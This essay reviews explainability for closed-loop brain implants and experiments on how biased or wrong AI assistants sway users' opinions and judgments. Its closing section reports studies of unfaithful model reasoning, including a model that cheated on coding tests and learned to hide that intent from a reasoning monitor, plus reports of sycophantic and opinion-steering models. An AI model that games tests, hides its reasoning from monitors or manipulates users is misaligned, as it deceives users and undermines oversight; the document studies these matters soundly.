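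Calculating attributions exactly for n inputs requires the model's output for 2ⁿ combinations of current and comparison values. That is more than a million combinations for 20 inputs, so software normally estimates the attributions. Many of those combinations would never occur in a real brain. The network was not trained on anything like them, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the attributions. Other methods measure how the output responds to very small changes in each input. These can miss a decisive input if its effect has already levelled off.

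Counterfactuals have a similar fault. The smallest change that reverses a network's decision may be a pattern of activity that no brain produces.

### When a faithful explanation is no help

A faithful explanation reports what produced the output, not just a plausible story. It can still be useless to the person who receives it.

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports an example from a clinician who had worked with a start-up. The company's model relied on a hormone level to make its prediction, but the level turned out to be a stand-in for a medication that only very sick patients received. Citing the hormone was faithful to the model, which did use it, but the clinician called the result "complete nonsense" in medical terms. A doctor who treated the hormone level as a medical reason might have tried to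 correct it, with no grounds for expecting patients to improve.

The same explanation helped with checking the model, which might fail in a hospital that prescribes differently. But the reader had to know enough medicine to recognise the stand-in. According to the clinician, the data scientist on the project liked the result.

Sometimes nobody has the knowledge to make sense of a faithful explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroscience* (Fellous, Sapiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a decoder's output can be broken down into contributions from individual cells, researchers can relate it to what they know about those cells. Other decoders may rely on abstract combinations of signals that correspond to nothing in current biology. Brain devices are particularly prone to this problem because their inputs are also hard to understand. Doctors understand the inputs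 when a model predicts a heart attack from age and blood pressure, but few clinicians are trained to read raw electrical recordings from the brain, and an explanation such as "beta was 3" means little to most patients.

### How often researchers use explanation methods

Explainable AI is rare in medical neurotechnology, despite frequent calls for it in medicine. For *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026) searched five databases for studies of closed-loop medical devices that used AI or other complex algorithms. Of the 161 studies they analysed, 14 (about 9%) used an explicit explanation method. Six ranked inputs by importance, four used SHAP and the others used related techniques.

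Even this small number overstates how often anyone explains a device to its user, because several of the 14 studies used the methods for research tasks, such as finding which factors predict complications of brain surgery or deciding which measurements to keep in a model of tinnitus.

However, some of the remaining 147 studies used models that people could follow. Thirty of the 161 studies used linear discriminant analysis, which gives each input a fixed weight, much like the imaginary stimulator. A specialist can inspect such a model directly, but the review did not count it as an explanation method by itself. The review also excluded devices with simple threshold rules, the kind of controller used in commercial stimulators for Parkinson's disease.

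Hardware accounts for part of the shortage. Implants have little memory, computing power and battery capacity, and a BCI has to decode movements fast enough to be usable. An explanation method running on the same device would leave fewer of these resources for the decoder. Some researchers suggest doing the heavy computation on remote servers, but this means sending brain data outside the patient's control. Others prefer models that people can follow directly, such as decision trees, although these sometimes perform worse.

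These limits are a good reason not to explain every decision of a complex model as it happens. They matter less for explaining decisions afterwards, because an implant could store its inputs and actions for another computer to analyse. But those records take up space. *Living with Brain Data* (Zhu and Marathe, 2025) describes an epilepsy implant whose users are asked to copy its recordings to a laptop every day, before the device overwrites them.

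### What clinicians ask for

Demand from doctors is also low, at least for explanations of algorithms. For a 2025 study, Schopp and colleagues interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland who work with closed-loop devices. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Only three brought up formal explanation methods unprompted, and they wanted to see which inputs had mattered most or to explore what-if scenarios.

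The clinicians cared more about what a device does. Eleven raised concerns about its outputs, including whether they were safe and helped patients. Seven stressed the need for clear safety limits, for instance so that an automatic adjustment could not endanger someone who was driving. Four doubted that training data could cover the full range of symptoms and wanted to know whether it included patients like theirs. Knowing this would help them predict how a device will behave, because a controller trained mostly on people with tremor may behave badly in someone whose main difficulty is balance.

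These counts show how many clinicians raised each subject in conversation, so a clinician who didn't mention safety limits may still want them. Eighteen of the 20 were men, and some joined through colleagues' recommendations. Schopp and colleagues also observe that clinicians in this field have few validated AI systems to work with. A clinician who has never had to find out why a learned controller harmed a patient may underestimate how useful an explanation would be.

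Clinicians also tended to trust a system when its recommendations agreed with their own reasoning or "gut feeling". This is understandable, but agreement is only a limited check. A useful system will sometimes be right when the doctor is wrong, and a doctor who accepts only advice that matches their own view will reject it in those cases. When the two disagree, the system's reason for its recommendation can help the doctor see which of them missed something.

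One clinician thought that doctors had little need to verify how a machine reached its result, but said the question was different for engineers, who have to repair the system and decide when to retire it. Doctors who take this view rely on someone else to understand the system.

### The NeuroXplain proposal

Building on the interviews, Schopp, D'Imperio and their co-authors propose a standard they call "clinically meaningful explainability". A system meets it if clinicians and patients can interpret its explanations, act on them and connect them with clinical reasoning, even if most of the model stays hidden. A system that recommends stimulation settings, for example, should show which of the patient's data led to the recommendation, how similar settings have worked before, what the medical literature supports and what the risks are.

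The NeuroXplain design adds a dashboard to Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research stimulator. Clinicians would see recorded brain signals next to the patient's activity, symptoms and current settings. Each recommendation would come with its supporting evidence, expected benefit and possible side effects. Clinicians could label it "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the system would store disagreements and learn from them. Patients would get a plain-language status message and a way to switch the device off.

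NeuroXplain is still a design. The published picture of its dashboard shows dummy data, and the proposal includes no test with clinicians or patients. The device is also an easy case, because its detector is linear and has only eight inputs. Attributions for it would be as exact as those for the imaginary stimulator, so success with it would be little evidence that the approach works for a deep network.

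The feedback labels could also cause problems, because a system trained to produce recommendations that clinicians find plausible may learn their habits, including mistaken ones, along with their expertise. Recording how patients fared after each recommendation would guard against this. Schopp and her co-authors also suggest using language models to present the analysis in a friendlier form, which could turn a faithful explanation into a fluent but inaccurate one. However, they call for studies that measure how faithful the explanations are and whether they improve understanding and decisions.

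### Whether reliable benefit is enough

One interviewed clinician said of closed-loop treatment for sensory and movement symptoms that "the main thing is it works". A serious argument supports this remark. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understands, including conventional deep brain stimulation. Schopp and colleagues quote London's observation that the opacity of powerful machine learning is not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making. If good trials show that a device helps, insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of an effective treatment, especially if the most accurate model is also the hardest to explain.

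The argument shows that patients and doctors don't need to know how a model computes its output. But the comparison with other treatments also shows that they still need to know what will happen next and how to change it. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown mechanism knows the dose, the likely effects, the common side effects, which patients took part in the trials and how to stop treatment safely.

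Patients also can't tell from an average benefit whether a device will help them. In the ADAPT-PD trial, adaptive stimulation worked better than continuous stimulation for some participants and worse for others, so each patient still has to find out which works better for them. If the device does badly, knowing that it usually works doesn't help anyone fix the problem.

Two further assumptions are safer for a drug than for a learned controller. The first is that the product stays the same after the trial, as a drug's composition does. A controller that keeps learning may no longer be the one the researchers tested. The second is that people agree on what it means for the product to work. They mostly agree about a blood-pressure drug, but they may not agree about a mood stimulator.

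A proven benefit can make it unnecessary to explain a device's computation in routine use, provided that the trials included patients similar to the one using it, that patient accepts the device's goal, and the device has not changed since the trials. A patient who has to take all three conditions on trust can't tell whether the benefit applies to them.

### What patients say when researchers ask them

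Another clinician in the interviews said that AI and training data were not relevant for "99,9% of all patients". In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, clinicians were unsure whether their patients would prefer explainable AI. One said that explaining things made patients more anxious nine times out of ten. Both studies interviewed clinicians, so they are weak evidence of what patients want.

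*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online discussions of AI in heart care with 42 patients in the United States. Participants wanted to know a tool's purpose, maker, accuracy and limits, and they asked about its training data. One wanted assurance that "people like me" had been represented in the tests. Thirty-one thought it important for providers to explain how they had used an AI result in reaching a decision. However, the participants were responding to imagined cases, and 34 had at least a bachelor's degree.

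A far larger survey had similar results. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found that patients preferred explainable systems and wanted doctors to lead decisions. The hospitals did not select patients at random, so the results cannot show precisely how common these views are among patients in general.

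Such preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* compares two earlier studies. Dermatology patients who weighed several features of an AI system gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to accuracy (20.6%). But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% chose accuracy for healthcare. Many people apparently want both but will give up the explanation to avoid a wrong diagnosis. Neither study involved a device that acts on the patient's brain all day.

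Zhu and Marathe's interviews with 14 people with epilepsy implants and three caregivers come closer. Most of the patients had a responsive neurostimulation (RNS) system, which detects seizures and tries to interrupt them. These patients copied their recordings to a laptop and uploaded them to the manufacturer, but they could not see the results until their next appointment, two to four months later. One man, who lost consciousness during seizures and did not always know he had had one, asked, "Why wouldn't my RNS tell me?"

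Participants wanted to know whether they had had a seizure, what kind it was, whether the implant had stopped it and whether they were at higher risk. Some were also curious what their brain waves looked like. Few of their requests were about the detection algorithm itself. The clinician may therefore be right that most patients with implants don't care about training data, but that doesn't mean they want little information.

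Patients can also help explain what an implant records. One man logged 15 seizures, while his implant recorded 19, partly because he slept through some. When his doctor asked about an increase in seizures, he mentioned that his child had been waking the family at night. This was the likely reason, and it could not be found in the implant's record of when the seizures happened.

Patients and doctors often relied on an engineer from the manufacturer who knew how to adjust these implants. The engineer attended appointments and suggested settings, which the doctor usually accepted. Several participants found the extra expert reassuring. One was uneasy that his doctor needed a "co-pilot" and wondered whether the doctor knew what they were doing. If the engineer stopped coming, the doctor would still have the authority to adjust the device but might not know how.

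There is less evidence about how well people understand self-adjusting, or closed-loop, stimulators. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with conventional stimulators about closed-loop versions. Opinions were divided, and participants mentioned difficulty in understanding all the risks. In the interviews by Muñoz and colleagues, 74% of researchers developing closed-loop stimulators named patients' understanding and informed consent among the most pressing ethical issues, and one said that patients can forget that the treatment is experimental.

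Patients who want less control over a device do not necessarily want less information about it. Some patients in the study by Merner and colleagues came to want only an on/off switch, but to use it well they would still have to recognise when stimulation was causing a problem.

### What each group needs

The four kinds of knowledge can be spread across the people responsible for a device, as long as each person has what their own part requires. For an adaptive stimulator, a reasonable division would be:

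| Group | How it computes | Why it acted | What it will do next | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A rough idea of what it measures | When symptoms change unexpectedly | Usual effects, limits and known errors | How to pause it and whom to call |
| Clinician | The inputs and the general form of the rule | To separate device faults from illness or medication | Likely effects on this patient | The settings and their trade-offs |
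| Developer | In full | Across many cases, especially failures | Behaviour after an update or in new conditions | The model, its data and its safeguards |
| Regulator | Enough documentation to audit it | After a serious incident | Performance and risks across groups of patients | Who may alter it and who must check |

Developers need the most detail because they are the only group that can correct the model. Regulators need evidence from many patients, so an explanation of one adjustment is not enough. The clinician's hardest task is finding the cause of a problem, so a record that combines signals, stimulation, medication and symptoms would often be more useful than an attribution alone.

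Patients need to understand more when the device acts on mood. Someone with Parkinson's disease can leave the choice of brain signal to a specialist and judge the result by how well they move. For someone with depression, the choice of what to count as illness partly determines which of their feelings the device is meant to change. They should know about that choice before agreeing to treatment, even if they never learn the mathematical details.

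Users without a clinician need to understand more. An accountant who installs an attention manager has to notice its effects, find the causes of its mistakes and change its settings by herself. She also can't judge its results as easily as a patient can judge a tremor, because she doesn't see the messages it holds back. A list of delayed messages with a short reason for each would help her more than an explanation of how the model estimates her workload.

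Explanations for different groups can still share a format. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, a health professional asked for standard charts so that non-neurologists would not have to interpret a different style of explanation each time. A shared format would help patients and doctors discuss the same event, even if patients got less detail.

Developers could also test whether people understand enough. Mass General Brigham's *new standard to better align implantable brain devices with users needs* proposes Human Fidelity, which would make a brain device's fit with its users measurable. One simple measure of understanding could be to describe a situation to the patient, such as a missed dose of medication or an afternoon of unusual restlessness, and ask what the stimulator is likely to do and how they would respond. A patient who answers well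 can supervise the device in that situation, even if they couldn't calculate its score.

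## Whether warnings and explanations protect users' judgment

A patient who knows that a stimulator can slur their speech can do something about it. Experiments test whether such information changes what people do, and many of the most recent ones concern language models. In these experiments, people write or reason with an assistant that is sometimes biased or wrong. Researchers test whether a warning, an explanation or a change in procedure prevents overreliance, which means accepting an output that one's own judgment or a check would have rejected.

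### Autocomplete that moves opinions

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 participants each wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote without help. Others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed and could insert them with the tab key. The researchers had instructed the language model behind the suggestions to favour testing. A third group read the model's arguments as a fixed list before writing.

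Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, people who had written with the biased assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. This average could mean that everyone moved a little or that a minority moved a lot.

The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone cannot explain the whole shift. Pressing the tab key cannot explain it either, because opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. That comparison is weaker evidence than the others because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. But opponents of testing were probably the most likely to refuse them, which would tend to hide a shift in this group.

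The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and modified organisms and right on the other two. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position whether it leaned left or right, while the control group's opinions did not change.

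According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them.

People can have good reason to change their opinions. One of the suggestions said that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, a serious argument that might reasonably persuade a writer who had never considered it. But the researchers chose which side's arguments each writer would see, and most writers thought the one-sided selection was balanced, so they had no reason to look for the missing arguments.

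In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an account of how this happens. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session, replaying the session on screen, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions appeared after a pause in typing, usually about two seconds. Writers often pause to work out what to say next, so a suggestion could arrive before they had an idea of their own. The writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion and, if so, built on it. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. This would explain why people who never pressed the tab key also shifted.

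The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but editing did not help them recover the point they would have made if nothing had appeared during the pause.

AI models can bias people's writing even when researchers have not instructed them to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (summarised by its authors' institution, the Oxford Internet Institute, in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*) tested several companies' models without such instructions. When researchers asked the models to improve people's social media posts, the models systematically changed the positions the posts expressed, even when asked to preserve the meaning. Different models tended to push in similar directions, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. The study measured changes in the posts and only simulated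 their effect on readers, so it does not show how far the models move their users.

### Why the warnings may have failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because similar measures had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some participants before writing that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. A disclaimer that the system can make mistakes, like those chatbots display, did not help either. With about 1,100 people divided among several groups and topics, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed that a sentence of warning did not remove most of the effect.

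A warning about bias doesn't explain any particular suggestion. A writer who sees the argument about cruel and unusual punishment can't learn from a general warning whether that argument is weak, why the assistant suggested it or what an opponent would reply. To use the warning, she would have to work out how the essay would have gone without the assistant, which she cannot observe. She may also overcorrect and reject a good argument because it came from the assistant.

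People are poor at recognising bias in such systems even when they form an opinion about it. A study in *Science*, described by The Transmitter, found that 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants frequently described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Someone who finds every suggestion fair will see no reason to discount any of them, even after reading a warning.

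The failure of these warnings therefore doesn't show that information cannot help. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may need help at the moment a biased suggestion appears, and says that knowing the psychological mechanism would make this help easier to design. People might change their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these mechanisms, and they measured only short-term effects.

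An older experiment suggests that effects may outlast the session. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified simulated medical images with a biased system kept making the same kind of errors as the system when they later worked without it. That task had right and wrong answers, however, and the effects on political opinions may be different.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

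The autocomplete experiments could not measure whether anyone's judgment got better or worse, because essays on the death penalty can't be marked right or wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

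Across three experiments, 1,372 people each attempted seven such puzzles. Most could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. It gave a short rationale in both cases.

| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
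| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

These figures include people who never opened the chat. In this experiment, participants opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles, including 52.8% of those for which its answer was wrong. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles for which the chat was wrong. The often-quoted figure of 73.2% is the same measure as the 79.8%, but pooled across all three experiments. In another 19.7% of the pooled cases, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, and in 7.1% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

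Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task and continues to reason. They count every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how common it is. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the intuitive wrong answer, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some of those who accepted the chatbot's answer would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have thought about its answer and found it convincing.

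The fall in accuracy is a better measure of harm than the acceptance rate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people opened the chatbot in only 52.8% of cases. If it made no difference when left closed, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points when people opened it. That is a large drop, though smaller than the acceptance rate suggests.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to whether the chatbot had misled them.

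### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that performs better than oneself can be the best policy. Their own figures support this. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet average accuracy with it was about 51%, compared with 45.8% without it. People gained 25.2 points when it was right and lost 14.3 when it was wrong. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. Access raises average accuracy if

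25.2 × p > 14.3 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 0.36. An assistant that was right only 40% of the time would still have improved the average score, provided that people used it in the same way.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad and leaves out other things the person may want, such as learning to solve the puzzle or being able to defend the decision. It also applies only to puzzles that people find hard. Someone who gets 90% of their decisions right would need a much better assistant to benefit from deferring to it. Still, the calculation is evidence that following a machine without checking is not always poor judgment. The case for deferring is particularly strong when a person is in a hurry. In the second experiment, which gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, frequent chatbot users under time pressure scored 71.3% when the chatbot was right,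 while people who rarely or never opened it scored 34.0%. When the chatbot was wrong, the frequent users scored 12.1%.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether incentives and feedback would make users more discriminating. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%). These participants must have become better at telling good advice from bad, because greater suspicion of everything the chatbot produced would have made them follow correct answers less often too.

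Money and feedback helped only partly. People given both got 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. For people given neither, the figures were 30.7% and 42.4%. Both groups therefore did worse with wrong advice than on their own, and the gap was no smaller for the group with money and feedback.

Participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. A later series of five experiments with 3,132 people suggests that money is not enough. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports, Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro gave people hard questions, deliberately wrong hints from an AI and the option of answering "I don't know". With the hints, people chose that option far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.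 Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. Feedback may be more useful than the payment Shaw and Nave combined it with, since it lets people discover that the chatbot makes mistakes. But only someone who already knows the right answer can give feedback, and people often turn to an assistant because nobody knows it.

Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed thinking hard did so less often. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns employers that the people keenest to use AI may be the least likely to question it.

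### Specialists who followed a coin flip

Expertise might protect people's judgment better than a general taste for thinking. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic tested analysts experienced in working out causes from data. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used the company's coding agent to assess a fictional advisory programme for farms. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to favour one option, picked at random. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

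The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that the researchers could predict 82% of the final choices with a statistical model based on the random assignments.

The analysts chose a reasonable option and the agent's arguments were honest, but the analysts' judgments were no longer independent. If a hundred analysts in different organisations use the same agent and all choose the same method, their agreement looks like a hundred separate judgments in favour of that method, although it may come from a single preference in the model.

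The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more closely on the numerical results and a fixed threshold for success, leaving less room for arbitrary preference. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid notes that this difference was not statistically significant at the conventional level in the main analysis.

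The analysts' own accounts left out much of the agent's influence. In a questionnaire afterwards, 77% gave at least one reason that the agent had supplied, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited the agent. Asking experts to justify their decisions is a common safeguard, but here it would have produced a competent justification for whichever option was chosen by coin toss.

The agent may still have been worth using. The 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and three made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it. They took 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison does not show that the agent caused the difference.

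### Explanations and acceptance

The agent gave the analysts reasons, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a rationale with every answer. Neither experiment had a group that got the advice without reasons, so neither measured what the reasons added. Researchers have studied the effect of explanations separately for years, using types such as the attributions and counterfactuals that can accompany a device's decision.

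An explanation can raise accuracy in two different ways, and only one of them improves the user's judgment. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, so that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer. Then

accuracy = (share of right advice × acceptance of right advice) + (share of wrong advice × rejection of wrong advice)

The table uses invented acceptance rates to compare an explanation that simply persuades with one that helps people detect errors.

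| Explanation | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Accuracy if AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 60% | 76% | 62.5% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 70% | 82% | 62.5% |
| Exposes errors | 85% | 50% | 78% | 67.5% |

With an accurate AI, the persuasive explanation produces the highest average accuracy, even though it makes people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. It works only because the AI is usually right, and a message reading "trust me" would have the same effect. On harder questions, where the AI is right half the time, the persuasive explanation doesn't help, but the one that exposes errors still does. Readers of a study that reports only average accuracy can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgment.

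In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had participants judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their performance. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made participants more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* describes an earlier finding by Lakkaraju and Bastani that misleading explanations could lead users to trust harmful models.

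More recent experiments with language models show the same pattern, with some exceptions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give readers something to check. A fluent explanation without contradictions lacks one of these clues, which can make an error harder to detect.

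In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how explanations designed to mislead affected 1,192 people's judgments of claims such as news headlines. When an AI wrongly classified a false headline as true, people believed the headline more if the AI also explained its classification. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, but were less persuasive when they had an obvious logical gap.

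A tendency to reflect did not reliably protect people in that experiment, whereas it did in Shaw and Nave's, likely because the tasks differed. People can solve the bat-and-ball problem by thinking harder, but thought alone cannot establish whether an event in a headline took place. To judge claims like these, readers need an independent source more than encouragement to think.

Explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. In a hard maze, a highlighted route let people check the AI's answer much faster than they could solve the maze themselves, and they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. The researchers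 conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so overreliance is partly a choice and not simply a defect of human thinking.

Some aids show people where to check without explaining anything. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people compare products using a language model that sometimes gave wrong information. Highlighting passages in which the model had low confidence made people considerably better at spotting the errors and left most other measures unchanged. Unlike the warnings about biased autocomplete, this one points to a particular claim, which the user can look up. Its value depends on how accurate the confidence estimate is, since people may check a false statement marked as reliable even less than an unmarked one.

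Across many tasks, explanations have made little difference on average to how well people perform with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 106 experiments. Combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave explanations had no significant effect. An average effect close to zero is consistent with some explanations helping people check the AI's answers while many only persuade people to accept them.

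### Thinking before seeing the advice

If people often skip the check, designers can make skipping harder through measures that researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these measures with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. In one version, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise that decision. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they had to request it.

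Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing advice and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, whom Shaw and Nave later found to be more vulnerable. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would probably choose the version with the most overreliance.

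Advice can still sway people who have already made a decision. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of trials when the AI disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. Among the Anthropic analysts, those who had formed a preference before the agent gave its opinion switched 60% of the time when it disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed.

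The second pair of figures allows a rough estimate of how much a prior opinion protects someone. Since a coin flip set the agent's preference, it should have agreed with the analyst about half the time. Analysts with a prior preference would then have ended up with the agent's option in

(0.5 × 94%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 77%

of cases, compared with 86% for all choices. That is some protection, but the analysts were not randomly assigned to form a view first. Those who did may have known more or cared more about the particular choice.

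Even so, the two researchers closest to the recent experiments recommend thinking through a question before consulting AI. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw advises people to form their own answer and then ask an AI to challenge or refine it, at least where they want to preserve a skill. Naaman, a co-author of the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. The advice fits what Bhat and colleagues observed, because a writer who already has an outline is less likely to start from the AI's first suggestion. But none of these experiments compared people who outlined first with people who did not, so the effect of outlining on opinions is still unknown.

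### Whether a model's account of itself is true

All these aids depend on explanations reflecting, at least in part, how the system produced its answer. When a user asks a language model why it recommended something, the model generates new text. That text may be plausible, and even correct about the subject, without accurately describing what led to the recommendation.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a factor that should be irrelevant and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the factor. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that supported the choice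 without mentioning the pattern.

Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which might be expected to give a more faithful record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints about the answer into the questions and calculated

disclosure rate = answers that used the hint and mentioned it / answers that used the hint

The average rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. These models are now old, and a hint in a test question is minor enough that a model may omit it without concealing anything important. Still, the result shows that users cannot assume written reasoning lists every influence on the answer.

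Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning, where a second model could detect it. The researchers then penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but hid its intention, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

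Written reasoning can still be informative despite this result. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's model card and safety report for a newer model, thezvi notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This suggests that written reasoning is more informative the more the model needs it to solve the problem.

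Training a model on how much people like its explanations poses a danger to users. This training rewards explanations that sound reasonable, and readers who cannot see what produced an answer cannot mark its explanation down for leaving something out. The same pressure that removed plans to cheat from the written reasoning could then remove mentions of awkward influences from the explanations users read.

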